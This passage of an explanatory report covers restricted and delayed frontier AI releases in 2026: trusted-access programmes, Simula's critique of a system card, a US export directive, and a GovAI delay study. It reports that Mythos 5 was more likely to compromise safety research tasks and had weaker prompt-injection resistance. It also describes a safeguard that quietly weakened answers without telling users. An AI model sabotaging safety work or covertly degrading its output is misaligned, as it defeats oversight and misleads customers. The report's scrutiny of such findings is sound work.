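A company can also sell a risky model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. OpenAI used similar trusted-access programmes to limit GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, a life sciences model, to users it approved.

Anthropic now builds this restriction into its product range by selling the same model to the public as Fable 5.2, with strong filters, and to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2. It doesn't have to repeat its capability tests for Fable, but it must check that Fable's filters withstand attempts to bypass them. The public couldn't make such attempts on Mythos Preview, because only selected organisations had access to it. If Fable's filters stop 99.9% of 10,000 serious attempts to get forbidden help, ten still succeed.

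A restricted launch is weaker evidence than a cancelled one that a company has sacrificed revenue, because the company still earns money from the model. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI charges three times as much for GPT-6 Rosalind as for its predecessor and vets the customers. Restricting access can be both a safeguard and a way to sell a premium product. Outsiders would need to know how carefully the company checks applicants and how many it turns down to judge the safeguard.

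### Criticism of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the first models that Anthropic sold as such a pair. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the models' system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They examined what the cards reported and did not test the models.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises what the card left out and played down. Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about training data contaminated with test questions, which can inflate a model's scores. Outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the best results, because these depended on Anthropic's private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer.

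The researchers also found unfavorable results beneath a reassuring headline. The UK institute's tests, reported in the card, showed that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Its resistance to prompt injection and its handling of self-harm had also worsened. Anthropic published these results, so the complaint is about emphasis. Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, so the sevenfold difference could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

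A more unusual complaint is about a safeguard that worsened the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. Secrecy may make such a safeguard harder to evade. But an outside tester could mistake the weaker answers for a lack of ability, and a customer could rely on a poor answer without knowing it had been deliberately weakened.

Simula found similar problems at the other companies, including declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Simula credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its rivals about contamination and how its models compare with competitors'. Restricting who gets the full model doesn't make up for an unclear card, because Fable's users depend on the same card.

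### When the government intervenes

Anthropic soon had to shut down both models for all customers worldwide to comply with an emergency US export-control directive. The June directive barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States.

About two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The request came out of talks with the White House's cyber and science policy offices. The Next Web described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Many of the details came from Altman's account and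 unnamed sources, and OpenAI hadn't published the terms.

Officials cited security concerns in both cases, but neither case shows a company's tests overriding its commercial plans. Anthropic had already decided that its models were ready to sell. OpenAI agreed to a request that would have been hard to refuse, and government involvement also gave it some protection from blame.

A government delay doesn't guarantee more testing either. Approving customers one at a time limits who can misuse a model, but it doesn't check the connectors and instructions each customer adds.

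### A shortage of computing power

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro tier. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of Astra had strained the company's capacity and that it wanted to protect service for existing subscribers. People could easily have read the halt as a safety measure, because Altman told staff that same week that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with its rivals.

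OpenAI closed the most expensive route to Astra but kept selling its cheaper plans and API access. It would have had little reason to do this if it had considered Astra too dangerous for new customers, so that explanation is unlikely.

### A count of delays in the EU and UK

Individual cases can't show how often companies delay models or whether delays are becoming more common. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and UK later than the US, or not at all, and gives the main cause of any delay or absence, as judged from public sources.

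Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays generally became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model was late or missing in either market.

The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%, mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. In nine cases, the main cause was something else, such as too little computing power, limited language support or a product that wasn't ready. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed a model, but the study ended before enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose models could begin.

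These figures provide little information about safety testing before release. A company that finds a dangerous fault will usually delay the model everywhere, which a comparison of Europe with the US can't detect. GPT-6.1 would not have counted as delayed even if the study had continued into the autumn. The causes of the delays are also uncertain, since a company may prefer to blame a regulator when its product isn't ready. The study does show that a late European launch is poor evidence of caution about dangerous capabilities.

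### Whether ordinary features got the same caution

OpenAI's caution in 2026 was most visible with its strongest models. On August 18, the day it described the training pause, it announced ChatGPT for Teens, for which outside testers later found no published safety results on individual features such as parental alerts. On September 29, the day after the news about GPT-6.1, it published safety results for dots, its always-on agents, and acknowledged weaknesses in them. OpenAI had first tested dots extensively and fixed some faults, but it accepted some remaining risk in this new feature while refusing to release a new model that had done worse than its predecessor.

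Companies have delayed a few launches to work on safety. OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's voice mode by a month, partly to improve its refusals, and Google held back Deep Think, a feature for paying subscribers, to run more safety tests.

Part of the difference is reasonable, because a model that can attack well-protected computer systems could do far more damage than a faulty alert. Improving a model can also help the features built on it. For example, an agent that stays within its instructions and reports honestly is safer when given access to a mailbox, a browser or a customer's files. But a model can pass tests of this behavior and still be used with an alert system that fails to warn parents.

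The public evidence may also understate how careful companies are with features. The cancellation of a flagship model makes the news, but few people would notice if a failed test delayed an email connector by two weeks, and the company would have little reason to announce the delay.

GovAI's study offers some indirect evidence. Image, audio and live-video features seem to have faced greater regulatory barriers than text. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, developers in the EU and the US got the API at the same time, but the web app reached the EU 71 days later. Companies can evidently hold back part of a product while selling the underlying model, although in Europe they did so mostly because of data protection law.
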